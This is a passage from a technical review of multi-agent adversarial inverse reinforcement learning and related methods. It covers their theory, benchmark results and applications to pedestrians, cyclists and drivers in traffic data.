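Single-agent AIRL is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if its reward term depends on the state alone. MA-AIRL's g_i also takes actions, so the guarantee does not apply. g_i can fit the whole advantage while h_i stays at zero, and the advantage depends on the dynamics and on how the other players behave. Yu and colleagues claim only that the shaping term reduces the ambiguity and should bring g_i closer to the true reward.

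Removing the actions from g_i would not restore the guarantee. In an LSBRE, the driver's value function depends on the pedestrian's current action as well as the state, but the shaping function h_i takes only the state. If g_i also takes only the state, the two generally cannot match the ideal f_i, even in a deterministic simulator. If g_i takes actions, it can make up the difference, but it then combines what the driver wants with how much the driver stood to gain or lose from the pedestrian's action.

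Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues avoid computing equilibria by estimating every player's policy from the data and then solving a single-agent problem for each player, with the others' policies held fixed. They prove that the observed behaviour is close to an equilibrium under the resulting rewards. But they also found that rewards learned in this simple way can produce undesirable behaviour when the players face different opponents from those in the training data, which could mislead an analyst.

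### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in three particle worlds, simple simulations where agents move among landmarks. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker who cannot move guides a listener to the right landmark. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target landmark while an adversary tries to stop it without knowing which landmark is the target.

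Each method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true rewards, not from people, and the training used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as MA-AIRL's own policies. These policies presumably chose their actions independently in each state, as MA-AIRL's do. If so, the experiments could not reveal the problem with independent policies, and they did not test the method on data from a true LSBRE.

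In navigation, the demonstrators' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for multi-agent GAIL and −391.3 for random actions. Both methods therefore closed more than 97% of the gap between random and expert behaviour. In communication, both nearly matched the demonstrators' return of −12.71, with −12.73 for MA-AIRL and −12.81 for multi-agent GAIL.

In keep-away, Yu and colleagues paired learned agents with demonstrators and recorded the first agent's return. It was −6.80 with demonstrators on both sides, −7.37 against an adversary trained by MA-AIRL, and −6.92 against one trained by multi-agent GAIL. Yu and colleagues count the lower return in MA-AIRL's favour, because a good adversary makes its opponent score badly. But MA-AIRL's adversary was more effective than the demonstrator it was supposed to imitate, and multi-agent GAIL's came closer to the demonstrator's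 result, which is preferable for predicting what people will do.

Yu and colleagues then measured the linear and rank correlations between the learned rewards and the true ones. Linear correlation measures how close one reward is to a straight-line function of the other, while rank correlation measures only how similarly the two rank situations. For multi-agent GAIL, they used the logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward.

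| Task | Linear, multi-agent GAIL | Linear, MA-AIRL | Rank, multi-agent GAIL | Rank, MA-AIRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, average of both agents | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

In navigation, multi-agent GAIL's correlation was high early in training and then fell sharply, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. The theory of the two kinds of discriminator predicts this difference.

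### What a correlation of 0.694 establishes

In keep-away, MA-AIRL's learned reward accounts for 48% of the variation in the true reward, and multi-agent GAIL's for 20%, based on the squared linear correlation. MA-AIRL therefore recovered some information about what the agents were pursuing, without any input specifying whether they were cooperating or competing.

A correlation also gives most weight to common situations, but the most important ones may be rare. For example, a learned reward for the driver in the one-shot crossing game could be correct except that it assigns 2 to a collision, the same as driving on unimpeded, instead of −4. Its correlation with the true reward across encounters in the LSBRE would still be 0.86, because both players go in only 0.8% of encounters. But a driver who followed this reward would go 88% of the time when the pedestrian was already going, instead of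 2%.

A low correlation can be equally misleading, because reward shaping can greatly reduce the correlation with the true reward without changing the best policy in the original environment. A more direct test is to train new policies on the learned reward, preferably with changed dynamics or unfamiliar partners, and see how they behave. Yu and colleagues did not report such a test.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) shows that even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough to learn a reward that leads to good strategies if they all come from one fixed pair of policies.

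### Results from other researchers

Researchers who later used MA-AIRL as a baseline often got much worse results. Liu and colleagues used the same particle worlds and the same number of demonstrations, and measured how far each method's returns were from the demonstrators'. In navigation, MA-AIRL's gap was 6.7, slightly smaller than multi-agent GAIL's 7.6. In keep-away, its gap was 12.3, compared with 2.0 for multi-agent GAIL and 0.3 for CoDAIL. In a chase between three predators and one prey, its gap was 280, compared with 101 for random actions.

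Independent policies cannot be the main reason for MA-AIRL's failure, because multi-agent GAIL also has them and did far better. Liu and colleagues were surprised by the failure and did not explain it. CoDAIL had an advantage because the demonstrators, like its own agents, predicted one another's actions, but this does not explain why multi-agent GAIL did better than MA-AIRL.

Haynam and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in three other simulations, again with trained demonstrators. In one, four cars at an intersection each earned 2 points for arriving and lost 4 for colliding. The demonstrators averaged 1.72, behaviour cloning −0.14 and MA-AIRL −1.62. In a cooking game, the demonstrators scored 24.3 and MA-AIRL scored almost zero. Haynam and colleagues' own method, which averages over the other agents' actions and needs no adversarial training, scored 1.71 at the intersection and 13.2 in the cooking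 game.

Both groups were promoting a rival method and may have tuned it more carefully than MA-AIRL, although Haynam and colleagues say they tuned every method thoroughly. Even so, MA-AIRL seems hard to train reliably. An analyst who applies it to road users should first check that its policies reproduce the recorded encounters, because a reward from a failed run is weak evidence of anyone's preferences.

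MA-AIRL also needs a great deal of simulated experience, and researchers had tested it only with small numbers of agents, as Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) note in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*. They replaced its reinforcement learning algorithm with one that can reuse old experience, which greatly reduced the simulation needed, especially with many agents. New agents trained on the recovered rewards matched the demonstrators better than agents trained on rewards from the earlier methods.

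## How have later methods handled varied people, crowds and hidden information?

MA-AIRL trains a separate policy and reward estimate for each player, and its theory assumes that every player sees the full state. A camera above a motorway may record thousands of drivers for a few seconds each, which is far too little data to learn a separate reward for any of them. Drivers also cannot see everything the camera records. Later researchers relaxed such assumptions one or two at a time, some extending AIRL and others giving up adversarial training.

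### Drivers who differ

*Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses one reward function for everyone and adds a hidden variable z that differs from person to person. A hurried driver and a cautious one would have different values of z, but recordings of both help train the same neural network.

Because z is unobserved, a second network estimates it from each driver's recorded path. Training keeps these estimates close to a standard normal distribution and requires the policy to reproduce a recorded path when given that path's z. The discriminator also takes z as an input. The training loop is otherwise the same as in AIRL.

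Gruver and colleagues tested the method on cars on German motorways and on aircraft near airports. On the motorway data, adding z reduced the average distance between simulated and real positions from 5.03 to 4.93 metres, or 2%. For aircraft, the distance fell from 670 to 596 metres, or 11%. The gain may be larger for aircraft because z can also encode where an aircraft is heading. The method does not restrict z to preferences, so z may equally represent a destination, a vehicle type or a habit.

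The learned reward is harder to assess because the true one is unknown. Gruver and colleagues therefore plotted the learned reward around a car and found a pattern that suggested the driver wanted to change lanes. Their discriminator, like that of basic AIRL, has no shaping term, so the learned reward should move towards each driver's advantage, which depends on the traffic that driver was in.

### Crowds as a population

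A large crowd has too many interactions to compute, even when everyone shares the same reward function. Mean-field methods replace all the other people with a population distribution μ, which gives the share of people in each state. Each person's reward, r(s, a, μ), depends on their state s, their action a and μ. In equilibrium, everyone responds to μ, and their behaviour produces μ.

This approximation is reasonable when people are numerous and interchangeable, and when each cares about the others only in aggregate. If 1,000 commuters choose between two station exits, one person's choice changes each exit's share by a tenth of a percentage point, and each commuter cares about how crowded the exits are. It is a poor model of the crossing, where the driver faces only one pedestrian. It can also fail in a big crowd, because someone who steps aside is avoiding the person in front, not the average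 pedestrian.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, combine this idea with AIRL. Because μ depends on the reward, a program would otherwise have to recompute the whole population's behaviour after every change to the reward. They avoid this by estimating μ once, from how often the demonstrators visited each state, and holding it fixed. This leaves a problem close to single-agent AIRL, with a shaping term that depends on μ as well as the state. They prove that fixing μ in this way introduces no error in the limit of unlimited data, provided that the demonstrators are in a unique equilibrium of the assumed kind.

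Researchers tested mean-field AIRL on five simulated problems, including the spread of a virus and firms' investment in product quality. They changed the dynamics, then trained new policies on the learned rewards. Mean-field AIRL came closest to the demonstrators' policy on all five problems. In the virus problem, its expected return was −1.71, compared with −2.16 and −2.66 for two earlier mean-field methods and −1.24 for the demonstrators. However, the new policies responded to the true population distribution in the changed environment. An analyst predicting how a crowd would use a new station would not have that distribution and would need to solve for it.

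The demonstrators in these tests also had the kind of randomness that mean-field AIRL assumes. When Chen and colleagues used perfectly rational demonstrators instead, an earlier method built for such demonstrators did better on all five problems. With even a tenth of the original randomness, mean-field AIRL did better again. This is encouraging for modelling human behaviour, although the study used no human data.

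### Acting on what each person can see

If the learned policy for a driver uses the view from an overhead camera, it will brake for pedestrians the real driver could not have known about, such as one hidden behind a parked van.

Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, study hidden information in teams of people and robots. They model the team as a decentralised Markov decision process, in which all members share one reward and each sees only a local state. The local states together make up the full state. During training, the discriminator and the estimate of future reward use the full state, but each member's policy receives only that member's local state.

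The main test was sorting onions on a conveyor. Cameras recorded four pairs of people as each pair sorted ten batches of ten onions, which gave about 25,000 pairs of joint states and actions. Workers have to avoid reaching for the conveyor at the same time. This is hard for a robot that relies on the full state, because the state includes the human's judgment of the onion in their hand. If the robot wrongly believes the onion is blemished, it expects the human to drop it in the bin and collides with them when they put it back on the conveyor.

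In simulation, the policies from Dec-AIRL led to 27 such conflicts, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL, an imitation method that also uses the full state. With a real robot, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues ran only five sessions per method, and the human partners followed a fixed routine. The human-robot teams removed 75% of the blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and 60% with MA-AIRL, a difference of about one onion per batch, while pairs of people removed all of them.

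Much of this advantage may come from the comparison itself, because the researchers trained the other methods' policies on perfect information and then gave them imperfect information. MA-AIRL does not strictly require training on perfect information. In its original keep-away experiment, the adversary did not know which landmark was the target.

Dec-AIRL is of limited use at a crossing because its players share one reward. The analyst must also specify what each player could see, but a recording from above does not show where a driver was looking.

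### Caring about other people

When a driver yields, it may be because waiting costs them little or because they care about the pedestrian. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these explanations by writing each person's reward as

R_i = r_i + w_i × (average of the other players' own rewards)

where r_i is what the person wants for themselves and w_i is their altruism. A selfish person has a w of 0, someone who values others as much as themselves has a w of 1, and someone who wants to harm others has a negative w.

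Watching one pair of people is generally not enough to tell an altruistic driver from a selfish one. Suppose going first is worth 2 to a driver and 3 to the pedestrian, and the driver gives the pedestrian's gain a weight w of 0.5. The driver's total gain from going first is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. A selfish driver who gains 0.5 from going first would behave in the same way. But if each driver meets a pedestrian who is late for a train and gains 5 from going first, the altruistic driver's total falls to −0.5, while the selfish driver's stays at 0.5. With a rationality parameter of 1, the altruistic driver then goes first 38% of the time and the selfish one 62%.

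Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this argument for players in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). An observer who sees each person in two groups whose other members behave differently enough can recover every w exactly and every r up to a constant. Forming these groups requires only one more person than the game has players, so for a two-player game it is enough to watch three people in different pairings.

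Their preferred method first estimates the players' policies from the recordings. It then scores candidate rewards by how far those policies are from noisy best responses to one another, so it does not need to compute an equilibrium. A second method assumes that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and fits the rewards directly. The table shows errors in the estimated altruism for random three-player games, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. All methods had the same total number of recordings.

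| Method | Groups observed | Altruism error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policies first | 4 | 0.024 |
| Policies first | 1 | 0.352 |
| Direct QRE fit | 4 | 0.040 |
| Direct QRE fit | 1 | 0.059 |
| Inverse Q-learning | 1 | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 |

MA-AIRL's error was more than three times that of guessing, even though the researchers adapted it to the altruism formula and gave it the players' level of randomness. Having data from only one group cannot be the main reason, because the direct QRE fit had the same limitation and an error of only 0.059. The QRE fit had the advantage of assuming exactly the equilibrium that had generated the data, and it became less reliable in four-player games.

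Villin and Dimitrakakis used a simulated kitchen to show what can go wrong when a method confuses the two parts of the reward. Three slightly spiteful chefs worked in pairs, and then a program replaced one of them and pursued the inferred rewards at a chosen level of altruism. With rewards learned from all three pairings, the program helped its partner almost as much as one that knew the true rewards. With rewards from inverse Q-learning, making the program more altruistic did not help the partner and sometimes made things worse, because the inferred rewards did not match what the partner wanted.

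The theory assumes that people know one another's own rewards, which is plausible for colleagues but not for strangers in traffic. A driver who cannot tell which pedestrians are late will treat late and unhurried pedestrians alike, and the method will then underestimate the driver's altruism. The theory also assumes that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone. The method needs repeated observations of each driver, but a camera at a crossing usually records each driver once, so the data would have to come from a driving simulator or from following the same drivers over time.

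### Solving for the equilibrium directly

When the dynamics are simple enough, a program can directly compute how people would behave under each candidate reward, without adversarial training.

In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) infer players' rewards from their behaviour, using a version of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with continuous positions and speeds. Players in a QRE choose independently, so the theory matches the simulated behaviour, unlike in multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL).

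If the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, the equilibrium has an exact solution. Each player's action follows a bell curve whose centre is a linear function of the state and whose width shrinks as the cost of deviating rises. Real driving does not meet these conditions, so the program starts from guessed paths and approximates the problem near them with one that does. It solves this approximation, moves the paths part of the way towards the solution, and repeats until they stop changing.

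The program infers the costs with the same feature matching as single-agent maximum entropy IRL, but it adjusts one player's costs at a time. It solves the game again after each adjustment, because changing one player's costs alters everyone's behaviour.

Mehr and colleagues tested this on 87 recordings of cars merging onto a highway in China. They modelled the merging car and the car behind it as players and treated the car in front as a moving obstacle. The table compares the simulations with the recordings. The researchers fitted the intelligent driver model, a widely used hand-designed formula for following another car, to the same data.

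| Average | Recorded | Multi-agent method | Intelligent driver model | Single-agent method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of car behind (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The multi-agent method predicted positions better than the single-agent one and about as well as the intelligent driver model. But it was the least accurate at predicting the distance between the merging car and the car behind, the only two vehicles it modelled as responding to each other. It overestimated that distance by 1.27 metres, while the single-agent method underestimated it by 0.44 metres. Its better predictions of speed and position may therefore owe less to a correct model of the interaction than the overall result suggests.

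The two-agent method of Muench and colleagues uses a similar approximation, but makes it around the recorded paths. This takes much less computation than finding the equilibrium from scratch for each candidate reward. The program works backwards along each recording to compute both players' local policies, then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable.

Once the rewards are known, the same equations can predict behaviour quickly. In a simulated zebra crossing, the program predicted 12 steps for a car and a pedestrian in about half a second. When Muench and colleagues made the pedestrian value the car's progress as well as their own, the pedestrian hurried at the start to clear the way.

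Local approximations can miss a better response that lies far from the current path, such as letting the other person go first instead of speeding up. They can also misjudge how much behaviour varies. In the zebra crossing example, the approximation understated the variation in the car's movements when the pedestrian was not cooperative, because the car's reward for keeping clear of the pedestrian was not quadratic. This error could mislead an analyst who used the approximation to estimate how consistently drivers choose.

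### Pedestrians on a campus

Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, applied Mehr and colleagues' method to pedestrians, whose exact dynamics are unknown. They assumed that pedestrians move at constant velocity between decisions. The cost features are distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort.

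This assumption made the original equations fail because people walk in nearly straight lines. The approximated costs then have almost no curvature, and the formula for the spread of each person's actions no longer gives a valid answer. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adding an amount, chosen by trial, to each variance. They say the change makes the simulated pedestrians less random, although adding a positive amount to a variance would normally make them more random. They have no bound on how far the change alters behaviour.

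On Speedway, a new dataset from a busy campus intersection, the method's average error in predicted position was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.40 for single-agent maximum entropy IRL and 0.29 for the best neural networks. The abstract claims a more than twofold improvement over single-agent IRL on this dataset, but that ratio matches only the average across all six datasets compared, 0.23 metres against 0.50.

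The error fell by only 35% on Speedway, the densest dataset, but by 48% to 81% on the five sparser ones. This is surprising because modelling interaction should help most where people interact most. Some of the improvement probably comes from something other than modelling interaction, such as fitting separate weights for each person.

The Speedway dataset is also smaller than its 500 examples suggest. After processing, Chandra and colleagues had 20 recorded paths, five in each of four directions, which they appear to have combined in threes to make the examples. Unless all 20 people crossed at about the same time, many of the examples combine paths from people who never met, so they cannot show how those people responded to each other. Because the paths were reused, the same path is also likely to occur in both the training and test data.

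### Replacing chosen features and finding deviations

Two methods from 2025 weaken the usual objections to solving for an equilibrium, which are that an analyst must choose the features by hand and that the computation may take too long.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, replace the chosen features with a neural network that gives a cost to any pair of paths. Another network learns from the recordings which paths a person tends to take, given their recent movement and their goal. The equilibrium then has a simple form:

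p(path) ∝ q(path) × exp(−expected cost of conflict with the others' paths)

where q is the learned tendency. Suppose q has a driver keeping speed 70% of the time and braking 30%, and keeping speed has an expected conflict cost 2 higher than braking. The driver then keeps speed only 24% of the time.

The program samples paths from q and adjusts the paths' weights for each person in turn until the weights stop changing. It then changes the cost network to put more weight on paths close to the recorded ones. Training took under 20 minutes with fewer than 100 demonstrations. In simulations where a robot and four other agents had to cross at one point, the robot was about as safe and efficient as one that knew the true game.

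For studying preferences, the method's weak point is q. Sun and colleagues intend it to describe what people would do alone, but they train it on recordings of people already avoiding each other. Some of that avoidance will therefore be included in q, and the learned cost may understate how much people mind a conflict.

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIRL's classifier with a different adversary, which searches for ways each player could have gained by acting differently. An opposing component adjusts the payoffs to remove those gains. In the one-shot crossing game, for example, suppose the recordings show both players always yielding. Under the payoffs used earlier, each would gain 1 by going instead, so the total gain is 2. Cutting the payoff for going alone from 2 to 1 reduces the total gain to zero and makes it an equilibrium for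 both players to yield.

Goktas and colleagues prove that this contest reaches a solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, for a broad class of games that includes all Markov games with finitely many states and actions. MA-AIRL has no comparable guarantee. But their guarantee is only for finding some payoffs that fit, and, as in single-agent IRL, setting every payoff to zero would fit too. The analyst has to exclude such solutions by restricting the form of the payoffs in advance. Goktas and colleagues also used the approach to predict Spanish electricity prices, and it did better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method.

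### What each method needs

| Method | Knowledge of how things move | Form of the reward | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | A simulator | Neural network | Reinforcement learning for every player |
| Mehr and colleagues | Equations | Weights on chosen features | Solving the game after each adjustment |
| Muench and colleagues | Equations | Weights on chosen features | Working backwards along each recording |
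| Chandra and colleagues | Constant velocity assumed | Weights on three features | Solving the game after each adjustment |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Transition probabilities | A value for each state and action, plus altruism | Sampling policies and rewards |
| Sun and colleagues | A path model learned from recordings | Neural network | Reweighting sampled paths |
| Goktas and colleagues | A simulator | Chosen formula with adjustable parameters | Searching for profitable deviations |

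MA-AIRL's main advantage is that it needs neither equations for the dynamics nor a list of features. Not needing the equations matters less in traffic, because engineers know well how a car's position follows from its acceleration and steering. Someone who can build a simulator for MA-AIRL can usually write down the equations as well. The hard part is predicting how other people will respond, and both MA-AIRL and the equilibrium methods compute that from the inferred rewards.

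The choice of features matters more. With nine features for each of two cars, Mehr and colleagues had to estimate only 18 numbers from their 87 merges, and a traffic engineer can check what each number means. A neural network would have far more freedom to fit chance patterns in such a small dataset. But a method with chosen features cannot discover a motive missing from its list. Without a feature for courtesy, it would have to use other features to explain why a driver waves a pedestrian across, perhaps treating it as a liking for low speed.

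## What has been found in data on real road users?

Traffic has become the main test of MA-AIRL on human behaviour, partly because a camera above a street can record the positions of everyone in view many times a second. Most encounters involve two people and last only a few seconds, and each person's next move depends on the other's. Engineers also have a practical use for the results. Crashes at any one junction are too rare to use for comparing street designs, so engineers often count near misses in simulated traffic instead. But Lanzaro, Sayed and Alsaleh (2022) point out in *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* that standard simulation packages follow rules that tend to avoid collisions, which makes them a poor source of realistic near misses.

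### From video to a simulated encounter

Alsaleh and Sayed (2021), in *Markov-game modeling of cyclist-pedestrian interactions in shared spaces*, applied MA-AIRL to data from three sites in Vancouver and New York. Cyclists and pedestrians in a shared space use the same surface, so they must work out between themselves who goes first and who moves aside. They are usually slow enough and close enough to watch each other, which makes LSBRE more plausible here than at a blind driveway.

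The work starts with video, in which computer vision software finds each person in every frame and links the detections into a path. The analyst then calculates speeds and accelerations from the path. Small tracking errors can produce large errors in acceleration. If the software misplaces a cyclist by 5 centimetres in one frame, at ten frames a second, the calculated acceleration in that frame is wrong by 10 m/s², which is harder than a bicycle can brake. Analysts therefore smooth the paths, but smoothing can remove a brief hesitation that was part of the negotiation between road users.

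The analyst then chooses features to describe each moment. An earlier study, *Microscopic behavioural analysis of cyclist and pedestrian interactions in shared spaces* (Alsaleh, Hussein and Sayed, 2020), described 208 interactions at Robson Square in Vancouver by speed, acceleration, and the distances between cyclist and pedestrian along and across the path. Such features leave out gaze, gestures and speech.

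Alsaleh and Sayed represented the cyclist's and pedestrian's rewards with neural networks and trained the policies with MACK (multi-agent actor-critic with Kronecker factors), which updates each policy using an estimate of future reward. Mah'd Alsaleh's 2021 thesis, *Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions*, describes the last step, a simulator that runs the learned policies. An analyst can start a simulated cyclist and pedestrian where a real pair started, run both policies, and compare the result with the recording.

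The choice of error measure affects which model looks best. Suppose cyclists pass a pedestrian one metre to the left or one metre to the right, equally often. A model that predicts a path straight through the pedestrian is always one metre off, so its root mean squared error is 1 metre. A model that picks a side at random, as real cyclists appear to, is right half the time and two metres off otherwise, so its error is 1.41 metres. The first model scores better even though it predicts a collision, which is a good reason to check evasive actions, such as braking and swerving, as well as positions.

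Alsaleh and Sayed found that MA-AIRL predicted behaviour and evasive actions significantly more accurately than Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL). GPIRL is a single-agent method, and in this study it treated the other road user as part of a passive environment. It allows a nonlinear relationship between features and reward, and assumes that similar situations have similar rewards.

MA-AIRL models both people, but it also replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and uses a different training procedure. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from modelling the interaction. A single-agent AIRL model with the same network would have been a better control.

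Alsaleh and Sayed also report that the single-agent rewards failed to capture the equilibrium between road users. This is true almost by definition, since a single-agent model has no second decision-maker. They further suggest that LSBRE can represent people with limited access to information. LSBRE allows for noisy choices, but it assumes that each person knows the current state and the other's current action, so a cyclist who hasn't noticed a pedestrian would need a different model.

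### Do road users play a Nash equilibrium?

Alsaleh and Sayed (2022), in *Do road users play Nash Equilibrium?*, compared two models of cyclists and pedestrians, one based on Nash equilibrium and the other on logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). The LSBRE model predicted the cyclists' and pedestrians' trajectories more accurately.

This supports noisy choice, but it is a weak test of LSBRE because a predicted trajectory depends on the reward estimate, the training algorithm and the learned policies as well as the solution concept. In simulated tasks, multi-agent GAIL, whose theory starts from Nash equilibrium, has sometimes beaten MA-AIRL by a wide margin, without anyone concluding that the simulated agents were playing a Nash equilibrium. Also, MA-AIRL's ordinary policies act independently, so an LSBRE model that uses them would simulate something closer to a quantal response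 equilibrium (QRE) than to an LSBRE.

A cleaner test would keep the payoffs the same and change only how the players respond to them. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the University of Leeds that came close to this. The researchers connected a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator, so that 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians could meet in pairs on the same virtual road. Each pair met 40 times, half at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked one, with the car between three and seven seconds away. Both participants were told to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

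Kalantari and colleagues used two sets of payoffs. One, adapted from earlier work, weighed collision risk against lost time. The other also took account of who had priority and lowered the payoff when both people waited. They solved each version for the Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise their choices, and again with a behavioural model called the dual accumulator.

In the dual accumulator, each player repeatedly adjusts the value of an action towards its expected payoff, given the other player's current probabilities, and then chooses by the logistic rule. In the version Kalantari and colleagues used, the values stop changing only when they equal the expected payoffs, which is the condition for a QRE. The experiment therefore compares Nash equilibrium with something very close to QRE, and provides no direct evidence about LSBRE.

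With the revised payoffs, the behavioural model performed best at both crossings, while the Nash model with the same payoffs performed worst at the unmarked crossing. Compared with the original Nash model, it reduced the root mean squared error by 70% at the zebra crossing and 67% at the unmarked one, but these reductions come from both better payoffs and a better solution concept. With the original payoffs, replacing the Nash solution concept made only a small difference at the unmarked crossing.

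In a Nash equilibrium with random choice, each player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs, which is a weakness when modelling road users. In the one-shot crossing game used earlier, each player goes 20% of the time. If the pedestrian's loss from a collision were 40 instead of 4, the pedestrian would still go 20% of the time, while the driver would go only 2.4% of the time. Real pedestrians who were more afraid of being hit would presumably step out less often. In a QRE, players' own payoffs do affect their choices.

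The second-best model at both crossings was a logistic regression, which beat three of the four game models. It predicted whether the pedestrian would go first from the type of crossing, the car's time to arrival and how long the pedestrian had waited. Studies of MA-AIRL would be more convincing if they included a baseline this simple, because it would show how much one can predict without modelling the other person's reasoning.

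Kalantari and colleagues fitted payoffs separately to each pair and judged the models on the same trials used for fitting, although their comparison also penalised extra parameters. They also compared the number of steps the behavioural model took to settle with the time real pedestrians took to start crossing. The correlation was 0.21, so the model accounts for about 4% of the variation in timing. The model predicts who goes first better than it describes how people reach that decision.

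### Near misses in Shanghai

*Multiagent modeling of pedestrian-vehicle conflicts using Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nasernejad, Sayed and Alsaleh, 2022) also applied MA-AIRL, to near misses between pedestrians and vehicles in China. MA-AIRL predicted trajectories, evasive actions and post-encroachment time better than a single-agent model did. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it, so a shorter time means they came closer to colliding.

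Nasernejad's 2021 thesis, *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms*, attributes the multi-agent model's ability to capture more complex behaviour to its highly nonlinear reward. That may well be right, but a single-agent model could also have such a reward, so the advantage would come mostly from the neural network rather than from game theory.

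Lanzaro and colleagues found that the multi-agent model had a similar advantage, again over single-agent GPIRL, in data on motorcyclists and pedestrians in Shanghai. The single-agent model treated the pedestrian's policy as known and predicted only the motorcyclist, according to Andrade Lanzaro's 2021 thesis, *Modelling motorcyclist-pedestrian interactions using inverse reinforcement learning*. That should make prediction easier, so the multi-agent model's better trajectories are stronger evidence in its favour than they would be against a baseline without this information. However, both models predicted post-encroachment time reasonably well, so an engineer who only wants to estimate how close near misses will be may gain little from the more complicated model.

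Learning from near misses also biases the estimated rewards, because researchers select these encounters for their outcome. Suppose people at the crossing play the one-shot game in an LSBRE, and a collision gives each player a payoff of −4. An analyst keeps every encounter in which both players went, but only one in twenty of the others. In the resulting data, the odds that a player goes when the other goes are twenty times higher. To fit these odds, the method adds log 20, or about 3, to the collision payoff, and so estimates it as about −1.

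The other payoffs would still be correct, and the model would accurately predict new encounters selected in the same way. But an analyst who took the reward to describe ordinary road users would wrongly conclude that they hardly mind collisions. The Shanghai models are reasonable for simulating what people do once a conflict has begun, but their rewards are not good evidence of how much people in Shanghai care about safety in general.

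### Competition in four cities

*Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) uses MA-AIRL to compare how vehicles and pedestrians interact in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It finds the most competitive relationship in Las Vegas and the least competitive in Singapore, and stresses that yielding to pedestrians reduces competition.

This ranking may reflect differences in the streets as well as in local driving culture. The study cites nuPlan, a driving dataset that covers the same four cities. *NuPlan* (Caesar et al., 2021) describes busy casino pick-up points in Las Vegas and intersections with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction. A person with the same preferences might behave much more competitively there than on a quiet street in Singapore. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to compare similar crossings in different cities,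 or show that the reward learned from Las Vegas data predicts behaviour in Singapore badly even when the model includes the street layout.

The vehicles in the four-city study may not have been driving themselves, either. *PlanAgent* (2024), a study of motion planning for self-driving cars, describes nuPlan as 1,500 hours of human driving. If the four-city study took its trajectories from nuPlan, its findings are probably about pedestrians and human drivers in cars fitted with sensors. Pedestrians might behave quite differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

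Even with perfect data, an analyst should not compare the size of learned rewards across cities, because strong preferences and careful choices can both produce large rewards. Comparing how each side trades delay against risk would be safer.

### Drivers among other drivers

Researchers working on automated driving, unlike road safety engineers, want to predict what nearby drivers will do in the next few seconds. Sackmann, Bey and colleagues (2022) built a driver model with ordinary AIRL in *Modeling Driver Behavior using Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Radtke, Bey, Sackmann and Schön (2023) then used the multi-agent version in *Predicting Driver Behavior on the Highway with Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

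*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) applies AIRL to much more data than the pedestrian studies usually have, using recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 roundabouts, intersections and merging areas. Every simulated car runs a copy of one policy and treats the other cars as part of its environment. The cars can still react to one another because they all move together in the simulator. The method learns one reward for all cars and assumes no equilibrium, so it is not MA-AIRL.

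After ten seconds of simulated driving, the root mean squared error in position was 13.63 metres for AIRL and 14.35 metres for behaviour cloning, a difference of 5%. The models differed far more in safety. With behaviour cloning, 10.61% of cars collided and 5.88% left the road, compared with 0.65% and 0.23% with AIRL.

The low collision rate may reflect a bonus that Konstantinidis and colleagues added to the reward, rather than preferences that AIRL found in the data. The simulator removes any car that crashes or leaves the road. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognised simulated cars and gave them negative rewards, so they learned to drive off the road at once to avoid further penalties. To stop this, the researchers added 5 to the reward at every step. With their discount factor, these bonuses total up to 92 over ten seconds. A car that crashes early loses most of that, so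 the bonus acts as a penalty for crashing.

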